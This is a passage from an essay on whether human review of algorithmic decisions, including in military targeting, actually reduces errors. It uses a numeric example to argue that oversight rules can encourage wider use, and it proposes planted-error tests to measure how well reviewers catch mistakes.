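But the reply assumes that the organisation would use the machine in the same way without him. Suppose that an agency makes 1,000 decisions a year by hand and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 50 mistakes. It would not dare to let software decide alone. A rule that permits the software as long as a person approves each result reassures everyone, and the agency expands to 10,000 decisions, of which 10% are wrong. The reviewer catches 200 errors and misses 800. His work was useful, yet the rule that put him there led to 16 times as many mistakes as before. (The extra decisions may have been worth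 having, for instance if they got benefits to people sooner, but the agency would have to show that.)

The two sides are partly answering different questions. If an organisation is going to use a system regardless, a weak check is better than none, provided it doesn't make others less careful. But an organisation still deciding whether to use the system should not count the check as a safeguard until someone has measured how well it works. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the agency could go ahead.

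An army could not publish its target files for such a review, but it could show inspectors or a parliamentary committee the results of a planted-error test. It could also keep a check as weak as B.'s, which at least spares the women on the list, as long as nobody cites that check as evidence that the men on the list are militants.
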